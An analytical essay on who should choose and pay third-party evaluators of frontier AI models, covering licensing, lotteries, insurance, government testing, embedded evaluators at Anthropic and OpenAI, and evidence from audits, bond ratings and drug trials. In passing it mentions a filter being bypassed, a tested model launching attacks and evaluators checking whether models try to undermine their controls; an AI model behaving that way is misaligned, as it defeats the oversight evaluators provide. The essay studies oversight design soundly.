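AB 1405 doesn't clearly threaten this kind of work, because most of it isn't an audit of compliance with state law, but some cases are awkward. California requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If a newspaper pays a researcher to test whether one company's protocol works, the researcher is assessing, on behalf of a third party, a process that the company needs for compliance. The researcher would probably have a good case that a journalistic test isn't an "audit", but the law doesn't define the word and has no exemption for journalism or academic research. The agency could remove the doubt with a short regulation before 2029.

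### Open testing, restricted findings

Reported flaws are easier to check than assurances, so a law could treat them differently. Anyone could test a system and publish what they found, but only qualified bodies could issue findings with legal effect, such as a report that satisfies a statutory audit requirement. AB 1405 comes close to this by reserving audits tied to compliance with state law for registered auditors, though it does not require them to prove competence.

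Suppose Tern's cheap rival isn't qualified, and reports after three days that Castor's model poses no serious cyber risk. The rival could publish the report, but Castor couldn't use it to meet a legal requirement. A student who got past Castor's filter could also publish without being qualified. With a safe harbour, this would largely answer the objection that licensing silences useful outsiders. It would also limit the economic harm, since only firms that wanted to do the reserved work would bear the costs of qualifying.

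Within the reserved work, officials would still need standards for deciding who is qualified, so the argument about timing applies almost as strongly. Fees for that work could still rise, and accounting firms could still have an advantage. Castor could also advertise the rival's report to customers who didn't know it had no legal standing.

BSA also points out that companies may feel they need an audit to defend themselves, because SB 813 lets courts consider audits even though it doesn't require companies to get them. This pressure grows with the legal weight of a qualified body's findings. BSA asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The clause would keep audits optional but give companies less reason to buy them.

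Outsiders would remain at a disadvantage before a release, when the most important decisions are made. Twitter's users could find the cropping bias because they were able to use the tool, but they couldn't have tested GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI was deciding whether to launch it. Open testing of an unreleased model depends on the developer giving outsiders access, and a promise not to sue doesn't require it to do that.

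Developers and their auditors might also ignore outsiders' findings. AB 1405 gives the public a way to report misconduct by an auditor, but no way to report a flaw in a system the auditor has passed. A law based on this compromise could require the qualified body to try to reproduce any credibly reported flaw within, say, 30 days and to state publicly whether it had changed its conclusion. The student still couldn't overturn Castor's audit, but the auditor would have to explain why the filter had passed.

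## The case for taking selection and payment away from developers

Castor still chooses and pays its auditor, although an auditor that has to explain why it passed a faulty filter may be more careful next time. Critics of having developers pay their evaluators argue that licensing doesn't solve this problem, because a licensed evaluator can still gain by being lenient.

### When leniency pays

Suppose Tern, now licensed, finds a serious weakness in Castor's model. It can report the weakness plainly, or describe it so mildly that Castor can launch on time. Leniency pays when

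r × V > d × L

where r is the added chance of losing Castor as a client after an adverse report, V is the value to Tern of Castor's future fees, d is the chance that someone detects the leniency, and L is the penalty if they do.

Suppose an adverse report makes Castor, the developer, 50 percentage points more likely to replace Tern, its evaluator, and Castor's future fees are worth $10 million to Tern. Reporting honestly then costs Tern $5 million on average. If officials would detect leniency 5% of the time, the penalty must exceed $100 million before honesty is more profitable.

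These figures are invented, but they show why the threat of losing a licence may not deter leniency. If Tern had six frontier developers as clients, each worth $10 million in future fees, revocation would cost it $60 million. Leniency would still be profitable unless officials detected more than one lenient report in 12. Larger fines would help only if Tern had the money to pay them.

| Remedy | What it changes |
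|---|---|
| Inspecting evaluators' work | Raises d |
| Fines, lawsuits or loss of a licence | Raises L |
| Assignment by a regulator | Lowers r |
| Pooled funding, combined with assignment | Lowers the part of V that the developer controls |
| Mandatory insurance | Makes the insurer pay for harm, even if nobody proves it was lenient |
| Refusing developers' fees | Removes fees from V |
| Government testing | Removes fees from V, and lowers r if access is compulsory |

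The inequality models leniency as a deliberate calculation. Experiments have tested whether payment also biases people who are trying to be honest. If it does, a larger penalty won't do much to reduce that bias, which would strengthen the case for changing r and V instead.

### Assignment and pooled funding

A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each developer, perhaps by lottery. Raji and colleagues saw benefits in this, Anthropic's framework suggests it for high-stakes cases, and the European Commission will choose the assessor for a few high-risk systems. If a lottery decides whether Tern works for Castor again, Tern loses nothing by writing an adverse report, and r is close to zero.

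Developers could still regain some influence. They would want a right to object to an assigned evaluator, since it might be working for a competitor. If Castor used that right to block strict firms, r might be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the penalty needed to deter leniency would be $20 million. Tern might also hope for consulting work from Castor, so the regulator would have to restrict that too.

A lottery also works badly if there are few qualified firms. If only two can test for biological risks, Castor has an even chance of drawing either. A newly assigned evaluator also needs time to learn the developer's systems, and OpenAI had a point in saying that returning testers improve their methods. The regulator could assign a firm for, say, three years and then switch to another. Evaluators would still depend on the regulator for work, so they might learn to write the reports it wanted.

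Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators. Pooling alone does little to make evaluators independent. If the developer Castor still chooses who evaluates its system, the evaluator Tern has the same reason to please Castor as when Castor paid it directly. Pooling works best when someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. The fund can then pay for six weeks of testing even if Castor would have preferred three days.

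If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the reports on its systems can stop paying. If six developers contribute equally, the fund would lose a sixth of its budget. A compulsory levy avoids this, but the developers would then share an interest in lobbying for a small levy. The fund's managers also need a way to decide how much testing is enough, because evaluators can usually think of another useful test.

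### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that developers would typically select and pay their assessors under the main proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Connecticut has already made one of these proposals law. A state department there may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme, and their certificates would help companies in court. The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that was too lenient with a developer would charge too little and then have to pay the claims.

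Insurers have improved safety in this way before. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, fire insurers founded the body that has written American fire codes since 1896, and car insurers fund the institute whose crash tests shape vehicle design. LawAI explains that an insurer can have a stronger interest in safety than its clients do. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't paid for that protection, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves on claims for all of the houses.

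But an insurer also wants to keep its clients, so it can face the same temptation as Tern. Suppose a strict assessment would cost it $5 million in expected business, and a lenient one would add one percentage point to the chance of a $2 billion disaster. If the insurer had to cover the whole loss, leniency would cost it $20 million on average, so it would be strict. If the policy paid out at most $50 million, leniency would cost it only $500,000 on average, so it would have a financial reason to be lenient.

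Existing policies are much closer to the second case. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. In this example, leniency would then cost $3 million, still less than the lost business. A law could require far more cover, but it couldn't make insurers willing to sell it at a price developers would pay. Many insurers are trying to stop covering AI risk. CSIS cites a press report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

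The main objection is that insurers can't price rare catastrophes. CSIS says generative AI fails outright three of the nine standard tests for whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see how their clients use and control the technology. A failure in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer couldn't count on most of its clients going without a claim in a given year.

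Cyber insurance had a milder version of this problem. LawAI recounts that most companies kept attacks secret when the law allowed it, so insurers had to guess how frequent and costly attacks were. Insurers later collected their own claims data but still struggled to predict incidents because the threats kept changing. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on this history to argue against relying on liability and insurance for AI safety. CSIS is more hopeful, but it estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and says insurers never developed a way to verify clients' precautions well enough to discipline them.

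Several proposals would make the largest losses easier to cover:

- CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return in exchange for taking on the risk of extreme losses.
- Trout (2024) would bypass insurers with a compulsory government programme, priced by risk, for developers whose models exceed a training threshold.

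A backstop or a bond shifts some of the loss away from the insurer, which gives it less reason to be strict. Trout's programme avoids this by letting the government set developers' incentives directly, but officials would then have to price the risk. Trout also accepts that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe.

Someone would still have to test the models. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs so that insurers can find out what their clients are doing. If an insurer hired Tern to test Castor's model, the insurer would want to know about any weakness before agreeing to cover the model. This seems to me the most useful part of the insurance proposal, because an insurer with enough of its own money at risk would prefer an accurate report even if it didn't know the exact chance of a catastrophe.

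### Evaluators that refuse the money

An evaluator can also refuse developers' fees without a law requiring it. METR said in November 2026 that it had not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its money comes mainly from foundations, individual donors and Britain's AISI, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

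METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and paying the developer for that use wouldn't make the test more independent. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. If it came to rely on them for everyday work, a developer could hinder that work by cutting them off.

Other non-profits set different limits on funding. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, has taken donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). Brundage defended this by saying that such people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. AVERI's funders also include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain business if audits became common. Neither source of money proves bias, but readers can't tell from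 the word "independent" which funding policy an evaluator follows.

Donors may also have preferences about the results. Some philanthropists give money because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and an evaluator might expect them to be more interested in alarming findings. This would pressure evaluators in the opposite direction from developers' fees. That is a reason to publish methods and data, though I doubt the pressure is as strong as when the company being assessed decides whether to renew the evaluator's contract.

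This model seems unlikely to supply evaluators for every release. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that it has to compete with frontier developers for staff. In November, METR's website listed 27 technical staff, not counting its leadership.

Refusing fees doesn't guarantee access or freedom to publish either. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and had no formal agreement that the results would inform a release decision.

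### Government as the tester

Government testing goes furthest in taking selection and payment away from developers. Taxpayers fund AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, so neither needs Castor's fees to stay open. Officials can also decide which risks to investigate, including ones that no developer would pay to study.

Their independence is incomplete while access is voluntary. In the inequality, V is then the value of continued access, which a developer can cut off. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, the government asks for a month's access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Developers can refuse that request. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because a refusal can lead to a fine.

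*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and proposes regulation modelled on bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or deter deployment of models that posed unacceptable risks.

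Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private firms do the testing, so his proposal doesn't settle who should choose or pay the tester. If Castor hired an authorised firm, the firm would still have a reason to please Castor, even though officials made the final decision. Officials' power to block a model would also make a favourable report more valuable to Castor, which might press harder for one.

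Governments have their own conflicts of interest. A government may want its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or may have promised voters investment and jobs. An agency that delayed an important model would work against those aims. Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves, so an American testing agency might expect little support from him if it stopped a release.

A government could also be too strict with a company it disliked. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This shows that officials can already restrict a model without the kind of testing law Amodei wants, though not that the decision was political. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* refers to the lack of such a process in its title. Amodei would limit the power to his four risks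 and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections could start with publishing the test results and letting developers appeal.

The shortage of specialists is a more practical problem. Public agencies compete for them with METR and the developers, and usually can't match the developers' salaries. Agencies can hire outside help, as the European AI Office does with METR, but this doesn't increase the number of people who can do the work.

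Aviation shows what can happen when the regulator relies on the company for expertise. Boeing wouldn't be the only one to decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, as an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out in support of the FRONTIER Act. But the FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing's staff did a large part of this work on the 737 MAX while Boeing was still paying them. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

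The inequality also applies to such an employee, with r as the added chance that a strict decision damages her career at Boeing and V as what that career is worth to her. A government could take the power to approve AI models away from developers and then, for lack of staff, hand much of the testing back to developers' employees. The FAA's experience suggests that a regulator should have enough specialists of its own to repeat the most important tests, not that it should be denied this power.

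### What companies promised in September 2026

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, the reverse of Boeing's arrangement, in which company employees act for the regulator. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

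On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the accord's message as "police yourselves".

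The accord does little to take selection or payment away from developers. It doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, so each company can find its own auditor. The external auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could therefore approve a weak filter that worked as Castor had designed it. The board committee would receive the auditor's reports, which might make it harder for managers to hide them. The committee would offer more protection if it also hired the auditor and set the fee.

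### What has happened since

Anthropic has gone well beyond the accord. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and set a condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

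METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These terms leave Anthropic with much less influence over the assessments than developers have had in ordinary one-off contracts.

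Not all of Anthropic's evaluators get these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader told only that an outside evaluator examined a Claude model won't know whether Anthropic could have blocked the report.

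OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

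Apollo's access to people is more restricted, because it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn about the warning.

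Several researchers think the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. It added that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

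Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine has its own conflict of interest, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support much of its criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

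Goodfire's role raises a different problem, because it would be reviewing its own work if it later judged whether a model it had helped to debug was safe. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and will help OpenAI monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, which may well make the models safer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for this work, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

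Both companies' programmes are also small for what they are trying to check. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. The investigation of OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face partly supports this. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

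Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. A month before Anthropic published its terms, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

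The October terms protect METR's right to publish, but they don't give it a bank examiner's legal powers. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, Anthropic would probably face awkward questions. METR would lose no fees, but it would lose the access it needs to write the next report, and the accord gives nobody the power to restore it.

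## Does payment by the tested party change the findings?

METR gives up income by refusing developers' fees, and a regulator that assigned evaluators would take on a lot of extra work. Neither is worthwhile unless payment by the tested party changes what evaluators report. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of this with AI evaluators, though the field publishes so quickly that one would be easy to miss. The best evidence, which comes from pollution audits, forensic psychology, bond ratings and drug trials, suggests that assessors tend to favour whoever hires them, sometimes without realising it. It is much less clear how much of this bias comes from the payment itself.

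### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. For the factories in this study, a private firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. Audit teams need relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and a firm can lose its certification for inaccurate reports. A firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Gujarat therefore already had a form of licensing.

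The system still worked badly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The researchers had staff from independent engineering colleges repeat the measurements at the same places. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit and 73% as just within it (75% to 100% of the limit). The engineers found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were just within it.

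The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system for two years. The rest kept the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the readings | Usually nobody | Engineers, who repeat a random 20% |
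| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, engineers took new readings in both groups. Under the ordinary system, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come merely from better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the reform. Auditors in the reformed group reported 39% of particle readings as just within the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

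Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

This is the strongest evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change their findings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, and their sample was too small to test each part separately. They also think the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone checked their readings. Without checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

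Some weaker evidence exists about individual parts of the reform. When the reward for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately on ordinary factories after engineers had checked one of their readings there. Rewards and checks may therefore have had effects of their own, but there is no comparable evidence for the central fund. A regulator whose only change was to make AI developers pay into a common fund would be copying a part of the reform that nobody has tested separately.

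The Gujarat scheme also had legal force. A factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and a factory in the reformed group could not dismiss its auditor. Even so, about 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. Most AI developers can still refuse evaluators access before a release, so ending payment by developers would remove only part of their influence.

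The size of the improvement may not carry over either. Auditors in Gujarat had been inventing readings, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. But in both jobs, an assessor who skimps on the work helps the client. An auditor who doesn't sample the chimney won't find illegal smoke. Likewise, Tern's cheap rival could truthfully report the results of its three-day benchmark and still mislead readers.

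### Experts who took a side

Many auditors in Gujarat must have known that their reports were false. Daniel Murrie and co-authors studied a less deliberate bias in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

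Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the researchers' method. The experts received free training in two standard tests and returned about three weeks later to score files for $100 each. A lawyer met them for 15 minutes and said he worked for one side or the other. Everyone then scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the case was fictional.

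One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a score of 30 or more usually counts as dangerous. On each of the three files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence experts did. When the researchers compared every possible pair of experts from opposite sides, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary error would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. The other test, the Static-99, relies more on facts such as an offender's age and past convictions, and showed a smaller difference. Across both tests, the largest gap between the sides was 0.85 standard deviations.

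Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that studies of real cases can't explain why experts favour their own side. In Murrie's experiment, experts were assigned to a side at random rather than chosen by the lawyer, so the difference must have arisen after they learned which side they were on.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of payment. Everyone received the same fee per file, so the gap came from working for a side, not from being paid. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the prosecution's experts might have scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

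An unpaid AI evaluator could therefore be biased in the same way. Fifteen minutes with a lawyer shifted experts' scores, and an embedded evaluator may spend months in a developer's offices. The evaluator might come to see the developer's staff as colleagues, though nobody has measured whether this happens or how much it would affect a report.

The experts were also poor judges of their own bias. When the researchers later showed them the results, those in the public sector thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, and older and younger experts blamed each other. Experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not predict who was biased. This is a reason not to rely on evaluators who certify their own independence, as Anthropic's framework suggests, since an evaluator could sincerely claim to be independent and be wrong.

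Later research suggests that the effect varies and may be more visible in what experts emphasise than in their scores. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes an experiment in which mock experts working for the defence or the prosecution judged whether a witness was credible. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two sides, but the defence experts focused more on evidence against the witness.

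Experts can also present the same score in different ways. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* reports a survey in which defence evaluators were more likely to favour reporting five-year reoffending rates, and prosecution evaluators the higher ten-year rates. An AI evaluator has similar choices. A report on AISI's test of Astra could accurately begin with the model's frequent attacks when the instructions didn't mention the internet, or with its very rare attacks when the instructions ruled out using it, and the two openings would leave readers with very different impressions.

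Some AI tests leave little room for this sort of bias in the scoring. For example, a browser exploit either works or doesn't. Other tests depend on judgement, such as whether an answer would really help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive. A court also usually hears from an expert on the other side, but if Castor hires Tern and nobody hires a second evaluator, readers have no other score to compare with Tern's.

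### When Standard & Poor's changed its customers

Bond ratings provide a better test of whether it matters who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a good grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it started charging the borrowers instead. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

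*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging borrowers, then rose until the two no longer differed. Moody's charged borrowers throughout the period, so any general improvement in the bonds should have raised its ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that came from less creditworthy borrowers, who had more to gain from a generous rating.

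The average rating increase was modest. In a summary of the study, which covered bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put it at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category and the rest not changing. The increase lowered borrowers' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year to a borrower in 1974.

This was a natural experiment, so S&P may have changed other things in 1974 that affected its ratings. But any such change would have to explain why only the bonds with the strongest conflicts of interest got better ratings. The study therefore comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to showing that a change of payer changed the findings.

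Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes that charging borrowers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having governments sponsor ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage-based securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but every rating could still have been too high. A correct ranking helps an investor choose between bonds, but it isn't enough for a government deciding whether to allow a model's release, which needs to know whether the model is below a danger threshold.

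Charging someone other than the tested party can also introduce a different bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but must hold extra capital against risky bonds, and a better rating helps them avoid that requirement. Insurers and donors who pay for AI evaluations could also introduce biases.

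Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared bond ratings from an agency that borrowers paid with ratings from one that investors paid. The gap was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. If AI evaluators behave like rating agencies, the bias should be strongest where a single developer provides most of an evaluator's revenue, which is a real danger when there are so few frontier developers.

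Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied complex debt securities at a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged the securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. An evaluation firm could similarly separate the people who negotiate with developers from those who write the findings. This might not work in a firm with ten employees, because they would all still know which client pays their salaries.

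### Sponsored drug trials

Medical research has by far the largest body of evidence on whether the source of funding affects findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and co-authors, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

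Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, although Lundh and co-authors rated the evidence for this as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

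Conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others. Readers of an AI evaluation should likewise check whether its summary matches its scores. For example, if the results show that Tern ran out of time, a confident summary that the model is safe isn't justified.

The review's most useful finding for AI is that sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard quality checks, such as whether the researchers assigned patients at random and kept track of them. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore have come from something those checks don't measure. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), which quotes the senior author, Lisa Bero, reports that sponsors can influence a study through how they frame its question and design it. For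 instance, a company might compare its new drug with an unusually low dose of a rival's drug, which could make the new drug look better even if researchers ran the trial perfectly.

Castor could do this too. It could ask Tern whether its model helps complete novices carry out cyberattacks, when experienced hackers are the real worry. It could give Tern a weaker version of the model, or only three days of access. Tern's staff might be honest and well qualified, and an accreditation body might find no errors in their work. This influence is easier to prevent if someone other than Castor decides the question, the time and the level of access, whoever pays.

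The comparison isn't randomised. Companies may choose to pay for trials of the drugs they think most likely to work, and sponsored trials would then do better even without bias. Lundh and co-authors nevertheless attribute the pattern to an industry bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a later study with a similar limitation, reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) that industry funded alone and in 85 of 106 (80%) that it funded jointly with others. Both figures may be so high partly because doctors cite successful treatments more often.

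Drug companies and AI developers also want different results. A company testing a drug usually hopes to find an effect, and careless work can hide one, so it has some reason to pay for a careful trial. A developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, and careless work makes that result more likely. The medical figures may therefore understate the risk of bias in AI evaluations.

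### Evaluators who need permission

Most evidence on AI evaluators concerns the terms they work under rather than bias in their findings. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Outside readers of such assessments can rarely tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

Evaluators who test in more depth depend on the developer's terms. Apollo had three days with Astra, and SecureBio needed Anthropic's permission to publish. These terms give developers influence, but they don't prove that a developer has changed a finding or that an evaluator has softened one to keep its access.

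A developer that controls which reports are published can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators test Castor's models and four find serious problems. If Castor blocks two of those four reports, the public sees two bad reports out of eight, or 25%, instead of 40%. Anyone who studied only the published reports would underestimate how often evaluators found serious problems, and might also conclude that evaluators are more lenient than they are.

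None of the four studies examined assessors who took no fee but needed the subject's permission to do the work. An evaluator can replace a developer's fee with a grant, as METR has done, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Control over access may therefore give a developer more influence than payment does. However, AISI and Apollo both depended on OpenAI for access to Astra, and neither's report was wholly reassuring.

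Researchers could use Anthropic's three tiers of access to roughly compare how often evaluators criticise the company when they need its permission to publish and when they don't. But the evaluators also differ in their access, their subjects and probably their willingness to confront a company, so the result would be hard to interpret. Studies of real court cases have the same weakness.

### A trial with AI evaluators

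A small experiment would not need unreleased models. Researchers could collect 200 records of models responding to dangerous requests and ask evaluators to score how much help each response would give an attacker. A developer would commission half of the evaluators, chosen at random, and a public agency would commission the other half at the same fee. The researchers would not need to deceive anyone, because both clients would be real. If the developer's evaluators gave lower scores than the agency's, that would be an allegiance effect like the one Murrie and co-authors found.

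Testing the effect of payment on whole evaluations would require developers' cooperation. Suppose six developers agree to accept any evaluator on a shared list, and a lottery assigns one to each initial job. In one group of jobs, the developer pays and decides whether to hire the same evaluator again. In the other, a common fund pays the same fee and a lottery decides who gets the next job. Because the first assignment is random in both groups, developers can't begin by picking the most lenient evaluators.

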